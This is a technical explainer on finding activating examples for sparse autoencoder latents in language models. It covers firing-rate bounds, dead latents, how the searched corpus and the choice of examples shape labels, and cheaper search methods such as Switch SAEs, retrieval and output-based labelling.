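If a latent never fires in a sample of text, a researcher can still put an upper limit on its firing rate. A latent with firing rate $p$ has a 95% chance of firing at least once in $3/p$ tokens, so one that is silent over $T$ tokens probably has a rate below $3/T$. For 10 million tokens, the limit is 3 in 10 million, which rules out very little. Michaud and colleagues found latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary that were silent over more than 250 million tokens, which puts their rates below about 1.2 in 100 million. Each pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent that did fire, so a training failure seems a more likely explanation for their silence than a very rare concept.

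The counts from one search can also predict what a longer search would find. If $n_1$ latents fired exactly once, $n_2$ exactly twice, and so on, then a second corpus of the same size should activate about

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \cdots$$

of the latents that were silent in the first. Ecologists use this formula to estimate how many new species another survey would turn up.

For example, suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10 million, and an unknown number of dead ones. A search of 10 million tokens should find about 3,679 latents that fire once, 1,839 that fire twice, 613 that fire three times, 153 that fire four times and a few that fire more often. From these counts, the formula gives 2,325 new latents for a second search of the same length. The direct calculation gives the same result, since 37% of the 10,000 are silent in the first search and 63%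 of those fire in the second. The dead latents don't affect any of the counts. If hardly any latents fired just once or twice, a somewhat longer search would probably find few new ones, and most of the silent latents are either dead or far too rare to reach.

### Training that leaves fewer dead latents

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of their latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this mainly by starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and by adding a second training goal for latents that hadn't fired for 10 million tokens. This goal trains the latents in that group that come closest to firing, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of each activation that the autoencoder missed. It adds only about 10% to the computation.

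Later work has looked for causes in the encoder. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaces the usual encoder score with one based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction. On layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, 77.4% of the latents in a standard dictionary of about 16,000 were dead, and tripling the dictionary's size raised this to 89.4%. At the smaller size, the cosine version had only 28.2% dead, so it had more than twice as many live latents as the standard dictionary three times its size. The standard dictionaries did badly here compared with Gao's, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

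On artificial data with known true features, the multi-step encoder from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* left only one dead latent in total across three runs. A competing method left two, but recovered the true features less accurately. A latent can fire regularly without representing anything in particular.

None of these methods shortens the search for examples, and they may well lengthen it, because a revived latent needs as many examples as any other and is likely to be rare, whereas a dead one needs none. Gao and colleagues flag latents that haven't fired in 10 million tokens during training, so 1 in 10 million is roughly the lowest rate at which a latent can fire without being flagged. At that rate, finding 40 examples takes 400 million tokens.

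Their autoencoder was trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a latent with that rate would fire about 4,000 times, while a search of 10 million tokens would find about one firing. The text needed for training also grows more slowly than the text needed for the search. For dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Ten times as many latents would then take 4 to 4.5 times as much training text, but ten times as much text to search. They don't expect this slower growth to continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually get almost no relevant tokens in training. Templeton and colleagues similarly reason that if learning a latent takes a fixed number of examples of its concept, training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents.

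### Why top examples keep changing

A common latent soon has more examples than any explainer could read, but its top examples still depend on how much text is searched. If strong and weak firings arrive in random order, each of the 20 strongest is equally likely to come from either half of the corpus, so doubling a corpus replaces about half of its top 20. In the toy stream, the two strongest tokens after five were "crossed" and "bridge", and "viaduct" had replaced "crossed" after ten.

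In general, when the corpus is made $r$ times as long, about one in $r$ of the old top examples stays on the list, whatever the latent's firing rate. The Gemma 3 27B latent from Neuronpedia fires about 89,000 times in 122 million tokens. A search a tenth as long would have found about 8,900 firings, but only about two of the 20 strongest it found would still be in the top 20 after the full search.

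The replacements often look much like the examples they replace. Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small that responds to the first position in a text, where its value is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. Whichever 20 examples rank highest, they are all first tokens.

The strongest firings of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. If a corpus mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge only three times, weaker examples would fill the rest of the top 20. The corpus therefore has to be large enough to contain 20 strong firings, which can be much rarer than the latent's firings overall. If a latent fires on one token in a million and only 1% of its firings are strong, finding 20 strong ones takes about 2 billion tokens.

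## How do the choice of text and the choice of examples change the label?

Two searches of the same length can find examples for different latents and can lead an explainer to different labels for the same latent. The results depend on what kind of text researchers search, how long each passage is, and which of a latent's activations they choose as examples.

### Text that resembles the training data

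Paulo and colleagues measured how many latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B fire on different kinds of text, using samples of 10 million tokens. The percentages for the larger dictionary are averages over the model's layers, and the last column includes silent latents.

| Latents | Text | Tokens per piece | Silent | About 200 firings or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
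| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | not reported | about 10% |

They chose the Pile (a version without copyrighted material) because it is closer to the text Google used to train the dictionaries. At a typical layer, the switch cut the number of silent latents from about 20,000 to 1,300.

The first row allows a rough estimate of how much more RedPajama text would have had the same effect. A latent that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens fires about once in 50,000, so a search of only 50,000 tokens would have found no activations for close to 30% of the latents. Making the search 200 times longer halved that share. If the share kept falling at the same pace, reaching 1% would take about 1.4 billion tokens. On the A100 in the earlier example, Gemma 2 9B would need about a day and a half to process that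 much text, compared with 16 minutes for 10 million tokens of the Pile.

Better-matched text therefore helped as much as a corpus more than a hundred times as long would have, at least for finding a first example. It helped much less with finding enough examples. On the Pile, 15% of latents still fired fewer than 200 times, and many of those probably can't supply the 140 different texts that labelling and scoring require. They still need a longer corpus, and the length needed is inversely proportional to how often they fire.

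The smaller dictionary had far fewer rare latents. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger one learned more latents specific to its training data. This is probably part of the reason, because if the silent latents were equally rare everywhere, about 15% would have been silent on the Pile too. The larger dictionary's latents are probably also rarer on any text, since it has eight times as many of them and a similar L0.

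The Pile may activate more latents because it matches the training data better or because it is more varied, and the measurements can't separate these explanations. They also count firings rather than documents, so 200 firings could come from a handful of articles. A dictionary's latents would be expected to fire on text like its training data, since they were trained to reconstruct it, but a researcher may want to use the labels on quite different text.

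### The length of each piece

Lengthening the pieces of text from 256 to 1,024 tokens cut the silent share from 15% to 5%. In a 256-token piece, a token has at most 255 others before it, so a latent that responds to something like a name returning after several pages cannot fire. In a 1,024-token piece, three quarters of the tokens have at least 256 before them. If the total stayed at 10 million tokens, the longer pieces came from fewer places in the corpus, which should have made rare topics harder to find. The silent share fell anyway, so the extra context probably mattered more.

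The explainer usually sees less text than the subject model did. Paulo and colleagues show it only 32 tokens per example and expect to miss latents that depend on longer passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut their examples to the firing token and ten tokens on each side, then ran the subject model on these snippets alone. Many latents no longer fired, so their snippets leave out part of the cause, and an explainer would have to guess at it.

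### One neuron, three plausible labels

Labels based on text from the Pile and from RedPajama scored about equally well. In the detection test, the median score was 0.76 for the Pile and 0.74 for RedPajama, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. A particular latent could still get different labels from the two datasets, as an older experiment on neurons suggests.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early Google language model that can represent a sentence as one vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and proceeded as follows:

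1. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels.
2. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, they took the ten sentences with the highest values in a collection.
3. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random selection.

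Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking out or handling objects. Someone who searched only one collection could have written a confident label that failed on the other two.

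This was typical. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random ones, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of 33 random directions in the vector space, although there was no reason to expect those directions to mean anything.

Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different group of neighbours furthest along the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

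Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections. The team divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This trend held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, but such a trend is hard to spot by reading ten sentences.

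Dictionary latents should be less prone to this illusion because they can be zero. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so every collection of text has ten top examples for it. A latent for song titles should be zero on most text without songs, so the researcher would get no examples instead of misleading ones. But weak firings can still fill the list when strong ones are missing. A narrow corpus can also hide part of what a latent does. If the researcher ran latent 2 from the toy dictionary only on railway engineers' reports, its top examples might all be viaducts, and the researcher could reasonably label it "railway viaducts" without learning that it also fires on road bridges.

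### Do labels for latents hold up on other text?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran the closest equivalent for sparse autoencoders. They labelled and scored the same latents separately on the Pile, C4 (another large collection of web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They used dictionaries for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open model.

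Average scores hardly moved. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. The scores of individual latents moved a great deal, which the team measured with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

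Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one latent's score from one condition to the next. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score in one condition says almost nothing about its score in another. For detection, the results were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
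|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples from one corpus | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Changing the examples affected the scores far more than changing the explainer, the model that wrote the labels. Researchers who compare explainers on a single draw of examples may therefore be studying the smaller source of variation.

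But this doesn't repeat the BERT result. A fresh draw from the same corpus changed the scores about as much as a new corpus did for Pythia, and more for Apertus, so much of the apparent corpus effect could be chance. The labels also stayed similar in meaning by two automatic measures, though these can miss differences that matter. Some of the instability may come from the scoring texts rather than the labels.

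Each corpus also had only 320,000 tokens, in 10,000 pieces of 32 tokens each, so a latent would have to fire once every 8,000 tokens to supply 40 examples. Of 300 latents sampled from the Pythia dictionary, 258 had at least one example on the Pile and 215 had at least one on Wikipedia. A longer search would probably give steadier scores, but van der Ben and colleagues didn't test this.

There is better evidence that some labels are too broad. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a latent, without a label, had it write ten similar texts, and checked whether the latent fired on them. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind test, people judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent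 were indistinguishable from its real examples, so poorly generated texts weren't the main cause of the failures.

Suppose a latent fires on only some recipes that mention watermelon. All its activating examples would contain watermelon, so an explainer would label it "watermelon". More examples of the same kind wouldn't correct the label, because they can't show where the latent doesn't fire.

The million-latent results probably understate the problem for rare latents. Tian and colleagues searched only 2 million tokens for examples. They kept a latent if they found 15 examples and at least 90% of these still activated it after being shortened. These two conditions excluded 79% of the sampled latents.

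A latent can also respond to a concept in one setting and not in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looks for Gemma 2 latents that indicate whether a question has an answer, and finds that they work inconsistently on new kinds of questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in classifiers built from latents. Dropping latents whose labels looked irrelevant improved the classifiers only a little on unfamiliar text, which suggests that the remaining latents were unreliable there.

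### Search text for chat models

A chat model mostly processes conversations, and it generated much of that text itself. Conversations include markers for each speaker's turn and content that is uncommon on ordinary web pages, such as a chatbot declining a request.

McDougall and colleagues took their dictionaries for the pretrained models and trained them further on conversations in which Gemma 3 had written the replies. They reused these dictionaries because earlier work had found that most latents carry over to a chat model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary for a pretrained model has a chat counterpart made this way.

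A label from the pretrained model is a good first guess for the matching latent in the chat dictionary, but it needs checking because the extra training may have changed when the latent fires. A published collection of conversations can help with part of that check because it shows how people write to chatbots. However, its replies usually come from other models or from people, so it may contain few examples for latents tied to patterns specific to Gemma's replies.

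*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, describes how a dictionary can represent a concept poorly when its training text doesn't suit the model. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models' activations associated with refusing requests. A dictionary trained on the Pile had no latent that matched this direction well, and the closest one was too coarse and less effective at changing the model's behaviour. Training a dictionary on chat data gave better results. This finding is about training rather than the search for examples, but the corpus being searched must also contain refusals before anyone can label a refusal latent.

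Suppose that one reply in 50 is a refusal and that a conversation has 500 tokens. Finding 40 refusals would then take 2,000 conversations, or a million tokens. If web text contained one comparable passage per 10 million tokens, finding the same number there would take 400 million tokens. Generating the replies takes extra time, but a million tokens is still a small job.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training dictionaries on a model's own text, even when the model isn't a chatbot. It reports that dictionaries trained on text unfamiliar to the model depend more on their random starting point. Searching only a model's own replies for examples would be risky, because they cover only the topics of the prompts. Researchers could search both web text and conversations, list the examples from each separately, and check whether one label fits both.

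### Strong firings or a broad sample?

When a latent has more firings than an explainer can read, researchers have to choose which ones to show it. Paulo and colleagues compared choosing the strongest firings, choosing at random, and choosing equal numbers from different levels of strength. They judged the labels mainly by detection, which tests them on whole texts, and fuzzing, which tests them on particular tokens.

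In fuzzing, each text has markers around certain tokens, sometimes the wrong ones, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing gets about half the answers right in both tests.

Fuzzing and detection reveal different mistakes in labels. One label in the study described verbs that link a subject to more information, such as "is". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scoring model could match the marked words to this description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many texts contain "is" without activating the latent.

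The table gives the median scores. The embedding test uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into vectors, then checks whether the texts that activate the latent are closer to the label than the other texts are.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over strength levels | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
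| None (randomly assigned label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A broader sample gave slightly better results on the first two tests. The middle half of its detection scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, so scores varied far more between latents than between methods. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of ten also helped slightly, raising the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74.

The fuzzing result deserves some caution. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds that on some test data, simple rules based on the position or number of the marked tokens beat language models at fuzzing, without using the label. Paulo and colleagues let the firing tokens appear anywhere in the text, which may reduce the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that fuzzing scores were unstable when they merely reworded the labels. The detection gap of only 0.02 is probably the better guide.

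For individual latents, the choice can matter enormously, and in either direction:

| Latent | Examples | Label, in short | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or words like "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food and meals, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
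| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first latent apparently responds partly to spelling, which is hard to see from its strongest firings alone. For the food latent, miscellaneous weak firings in the broader sample obscured a clear pattern, and the explainer described ordinary grammar instead.

Labels written from the strongest firings were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the latent, but they missed more of the weak firings. The tests put these labels at a disadvantage, since only ten of the 100 activating texts came from the strongest tenth of the firings. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on top examples alone would have hidden the labels' failure to cover weak firings.

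Which label is better depends on its use. The narrow one may suit someone who wants to know what a latent represents most clearly, and strong firings also contribute more to the reconstruction of an activation. But when the latent fires in a new text, it will usually be an ordinary firing. For the Gemma 3 latent with 89,000 firings, the top 20 are about 0.02% of the total.

Many projects now mix top examples with others from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, shows the explainer ten top examples and five others, sampled so that stronger activations are more likely to be chosen. This gives the explainer some clear cases and a sense of what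 else activates the latent.

### What the cache has to keep

Such a mixture is possible only if the cache contains weaker firings. Storing the 20 strongest firings per latent takes only 3.8 GB for a million latents with 32 tokens per example, but adding random firings later takes another pass.

Adding 200 random firings per latent, in the proportions Anthropic used, brings the total to 42 GB. Sorting the 200 by strength and dividing them into ten groups of 20 approximates the latent's whole range well. A team that wants only four examples from each group can discard the rest after the search, which leaves 60 examples per latent and 11.5 GB. The random sample takes almost no extra computation because the search has already found those firings.

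Some tests also depend on the choice of examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a model four activating examples and one text on which the latent doesn't fire, and asks it to find the odd one out. All four examples come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the latent's activation range. A cache of only the top examples could supply the highest tenth at best.

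*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies dictionaries for medical text, searches 49 million tokens, keeps at most 5,000 examples per latent, and gives the explainer 40 of them from different levels of activation strength. The limit stops common latents from filling the disk, but the 5,000 examples are representative only if the program selects them by reservoir sampling or a similar method. The project also skips latents with fewer than 250 examples, so a latent needs about one example per 196,000 tokens to get a label.

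These choices limit later work that reuses the examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes its examples from Neuronpedia's public archive, ranks them by their highest activation, and keeps up to 12 per latent. It can't include a firing that Neuronpedia didn't save, or text that Neuronpedia didn't search.

For the rarest latents, choosing between strong and random firings makes no difference. If a latent fires 40 times in the whole corpus and the explainer is given 40 examples, every method selects the same ones. Only different or additional text can change the examples.

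## Which shortcuts make the search cheaper, and what do they lose?

Finding examples of rare latents takes more text, and the subject model and encoder must process every extra token. Some shortcuts reduce the computation per token and leave the examples almost unchanged. Processing less text, or labelling a latent without searching for examples, can save much more computation but may change what the label describes.

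### Less work for each token

A language model's layers run in order, so later layers can't change activations that earlier layers have already produced. A search at layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B can therefore stop there and still find the same examples. With the 131,072-latent dictionary, this cuts the computation from 17.1 billion operations per token to about 9.1 billion. The only loss is that the run doesn't produce activations for later layers.

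The encoder can also skip latents that nobody plans to label, because each latent has its own weights. Delphi's example command labels only 100 latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, encoding 100 latents instead of 131,072 removes nearly all of the encoder's computation, but that is only about 6% of the total. The reduction is much larger for the 49 million Gemma 3 latents. Encoding a tenth of them would take 103 billion operations per token instead of 544 billion.

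With TopK, encoding a single latent doesn't show whether it fires, because a latent fires only if its value is among the k largest on that token. One solution is to encode every latent once and save the kth-largest value for each token. Later passes over the same text can then encode a single latent and compare its value with the saved one. At two bytes per token, the saved values for 100 million tokens take only 200 MB.

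Training a dictionary already runs a lot of text through the subject model and the encoder, so a program could record examples at the same time. But latents change during training, and one that fires on rivers early on may fire on loans by the end. The safest examples come from the last part of the run, when training adjusts the weights in ever smaller steps. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the step size over the last fifth of runs of about 820 million tokens. That fifth covers about 164 million tokens, more than Anthropic's entire search. In Gao and colleagues' 40-billion-token run, the last 1% would give, on average, 40 examples of a latent that fires on one token in 10 million.

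Training programs usually shuffle the activations, so the program also has to save every firing with its position and sort them afterwards. For 400 million tokens and an L0 of 50, that takes 240 GB. Some weak firings may also disappear when the final weights are applied. People who download a finished dictionary can't use this shortcut.

Storing numbers less precisely saves disk space but no computation. Using one byte per number instead of two would halve the 1.4 TB of activations in the earlier example, but rounding can change which latents fire. Suppose an activation in the toy example is (0.6, 2, 0.1). Latent 2 has weights (2, 0, −1) and a constant of −1, so it fires with strength 0.1. If we round the activation to the nearest half, it becomes (0.5, 2, 0), and the latent's value falls to zero, so it no longer fires.

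Rounding the latent values is safer, because the encoder has already determined which latents fire. Explainers don't need much precision either. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that gives the strength of each firing on a scale from 0 to 10, and one byte can represent 256 levels. Storing each strength in one byte instead of four would shrink the list of non-zero values from 60 GB to 45 GB.

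### Cheaper encoders

Mudide's team wanted to make dictionaries cheaper to train, but their design also makes encoding cheaper during a search. A Switch SAE divides the latents into groups called experts. For each activation, a small router gives every expert a score and picks the highest, and the encoder computes only that expert's latents. With $N$ experts, the number of operations falls from $2dM$ to

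$$2d\left(\frac{M}{N} + N\right)$$

where the second term is the router's work. The largest number of experts tested was 128, in a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. Each expert then has 192 latents, so the encoder and router together compute 320 values per token instead of 24,576, a 77-fold reduction. Mudide and colleagues put it at up to 128-fold because they treat the router's work as negligible. That would be true of a 34-million-latent dictionary, where 128 experts would cut the encoder's work from about 560 billion operations per token to 4.4 billion.

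Switch SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK dictionaries of the same size. On Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 96.1% for TopK. The gap was larger for dictionaries trained on the outputs of individual steps inside a layer. In one test, GPT-2 ran with the output of its layer 2 MLP (the step after attention) replaced by a reconstruction. The Switch SAE scored 0.70 on how well the model still predicted text, and TopK scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

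Different experts also learn copies of the same latent. In the Switch dictionaries, typically 5% to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate, while the ordinary TopK dictionaries had none. If two copies split a concept's firings equally, each needs twice as much text to reach 40 examples, and the explainer has to label the same concept twice. In the detection test, labels for Switch latents correctly matched more of the texts on which the latent fired than labels for TopK latents did, but they also wrongly matched more texts on which it did not fire.

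KronSAE, the design proposed in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, computes fewer values than it has latents and gets each latent from a pair of them. If both values are positive, the latent's value is the square root of their product, so 4 and 9 give 6. Otherwise, the latent doesn't fire. Pairing each value in one group of four with each value in another gives 16 latents from eight computed values. In general, a group of $m$ values and a group of $n$ values give $mn$ latents from $m+n$ computed values.

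In one example, the first value in a pair responds to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spirituality. When the second value responds to directions and regions, the latent for the pair fires only on directional terms, so it can have a clear label even if the individual values don't.

KronSAE cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, and most of its labels scored at least as well as those for ordinary dictionaries. The tests covered only two small models, with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, and dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents. KronSAE's latents fired less often than those in a TopK dictionary of the same size, so finding enough examples takes more text, which offsets some of the saving.

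The saving depends on the encoder's share of the search's computation. Cutting the encoder's operations by 40% saves less than 3% of the total for the single dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B, but 36% for the 49 million Gemma 3 latents. Both designs require training a new dictionary, so they can't speed up a search for latents researchers are already studying.

### A second pass for the latents that fall short

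Most latents in a dictionary don't need a long search. In the 131,000-latent dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of latents fired 200 times or fewer in 10 million tokens of RedPajama. A team could search 10 million tokens for examples of all the latents, then another 90 million for examples of only that 30%.

The second pass needs 30% of the encoder's usual work but all of the subject model's, because nobody knows in advance which tokens will activate a rare latent. Compared with encoding every latent on all 100 million tokens, the share of the computation saved is

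$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7 \times 2dM}{2N + 2dM}$$

where $N$ is again the number of parameters in the subject model. The table gives the result for that dictionary and for the Gemma 3 27B dictionaries, assuming that 30% of their latents fall short too.

| | Gemma 2 9B, one dictionary | Gemma 3 27B, every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 131,072 | 49 million |
| Model, billion operations per token | 18 | 54 |
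| Encoder, first pass | 0.9 | 490 |
| Encoder, second pass | 0.3 | 147 |
| Operations if every latent is encoded throughout | $1.89 \times 10^{18}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Operations with two passes | $1.83 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Saving | 3% | 57% |

For a single dictionary, splitting the search into two passes has little benefit if the team already knows that it will search 100 million tokens. But the first pass can show whether a longer search is needed, and stopping after 10 million tokens avoids 90% of the computation. Saving the activations from the first pass wouldn't reduce the computation needed for the second, because the second uses new text.

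The second pass would still leave many latents with too few examples. Earlier figures from the same dictionary suggest that searching 200 times as many tokens halves the share of such latents. At that rate, going from 10 million tokens to 100 million would reduce the share from 30% to about 22%. A third pass could search only for examples of those latents, but the subject model would again have to process every token.

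Latents that had enough examples after the first pass also end up with weaker top examples, because the search covered only 10 million tokens. A full search of 100 million tokens would have replaced about nine in ten of those examples. This matters less if the explainer reads mostly random examples.

### Looking where a rare latent is likely to fire

To reduce the subject model's share of the work, researchers have to choose which texts it processes. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a way to do this for training. They wanted dictionaries that represent rare concepts in one field, such as physics, without scaling up to a billion latents. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B and proceeded as follows:

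1. They took 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed.
2. They searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for similar passages, and kept 13.9 million tokens.
3. They trained the general dictionary further on those passages.

They compared several ways of finding similar passages. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the seed and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector and looks for vectors close to the seed's, so it can match passages that use different words. A third method took the top 1% of passages from one of these searches and re-ranked them by how similarly each passage and the seed would change the dictionary's weights in training.

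Dense retrieval gave better dictionaries than BM25, and both gave better dictionaries than training on the whole collection. The BM25 dictionary did reasonably well on other physics papers but much worse on physics questions and answers, which have a different format. Re-ranking improved dense retrieval only slightly. The dictionary trained on passages from dense retrieval had latents for more of the rare words in physics papers than the one trained on the whole collection. The results for toxic text were similar.

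The same retrieval could shorten a search for examples. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10 million, and all its firings are in the 1% of the corpus that is most like physics. Within that 1%, it fires on one token in 100,000, so finding 40 examples takes 4 million tokens instead of 400 million. A retrieval model with 110 million parameters still has to process all 400 million tokens, but it needs only about 1.4% as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 8B. The whole search would take around one fortieth of the computation needed to run Llama on all 400 million tokens. Searches for other latents can also reuse the text vectors.

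However, retrieval requires an initial guess about the latent. Muhamed and colleagues had one because they chose the field themselves, but someone labelling an unknown latent has no obvious seed. A short first search might supply a few examples, and in another experiment the team retrieved 8 million relevant tokens using only five short biographies. But if latent 2 from the toy dictionary had fired three times in the first search, always on toll bridges, retrieval would return more toll bridges and the explainer would probably write "toll bridges". Forty examples selected this way are weaker evidence for a label than 40 from an ordinary search, because they were chosen to resemble the first three.

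Firing rates measured on retrieved text will be far too high, so researchers should keep some ordinary text in the search, especially for testing the label. Retrieved passages that don't activate the latent are also useful for scoring.

### Generating text for silent latents

Silent latents have no known activating examples to use as seeds, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues guessed what these latents respond to from the words that the latents make the model more or less likely to predict. They sampled 1,850 latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's search, all from Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. For each latent, they had Gemini write 150 sentences that fitted the guess, and they built another 1,450 short sequences by combining the affected words at random.

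Of the sampled latents in dictionaries for the activations passed between layers, 62% fired on at least one of these texts, compared with only 9% of those in dictionaries for MLP outputs. One latent that hadn't fired before did so on a sentence about player choices and branching narratives, and the latent's output words were also about games and players.

Gemini's sentences activated only 12% of the revived latents. A prompt consisting of a start-of-text marker and one other token activated 73%. A latent that fires on such an unusual input may not respond to anything recognisable in ordinary writing. The study also doesn't report how many latents would have fired on randomly chosen words. The study is good evidence that many latents classed as dead can fire, but weaker evidence that the guesses about them were correct.

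The 1,600 texts contain roughly 14,000 tokens if Gemini's sentences average 20 tokens. That is very little for one latent, but generating a separate set for each of a million latents would take 14 billion tokens, so this approach makes sense only for latents that an ordinary search has missed.

### Labels from a latent's effect on the output

An explainer can also label a latent directly from the words it promotes. The simplest version, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj, multiplies the latent's direction by the weights the model uses to score each possible next token. The explainer then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

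Latent 2's direction in the toy dictionary is (0.5, 0.25, −0.2). Suppose the output weights are (3, 0, −1) for "toll", (2, 1, −1) for "river" and (0, 1, 2) for "the". If we leave out a rescaling step, the scores are 1.7, 1.45 and −0.15. The latent therefore promotes "toll" and "river", although it fires on "bridge". An explainer might guess from this list that the latent relates to crossing rivers, which is close, but the list doesn't show that it fires on "bridge".

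A second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the latent fixed at a high value, and averages the change in every token's score. This includes effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

The team judged the labels with two tests. In the first, a model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five produce higher activations on average, so it fails if none of the ten sentences activates the latent. In the second, the subject model writes texts with the latent amplified, and a judge tries to pick them out from two other sets, each written with a different latent amplified. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

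The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for three groups of dictionaries. The last row is for labels written from all three kinds of evidence together.

| Evidence shown to the explainer | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input | Output | GPT-2 small, between layers: input | Output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
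| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |

Labels based on output were much worse than labels based on top examples at describing what activates a latent. On the output test, which should favour them, they did only slightly better than top examples, and in some cases no better. Their best result was for dictionaries between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, where labels that combined the two output methods came within 3.5 percentage points of top examples on the input test.

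Combining all the evidence improved the input scores, which suggests that output words are a useful addition to examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires mainly in passages about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. But adding output words to the examples still requires the full search for those examples.

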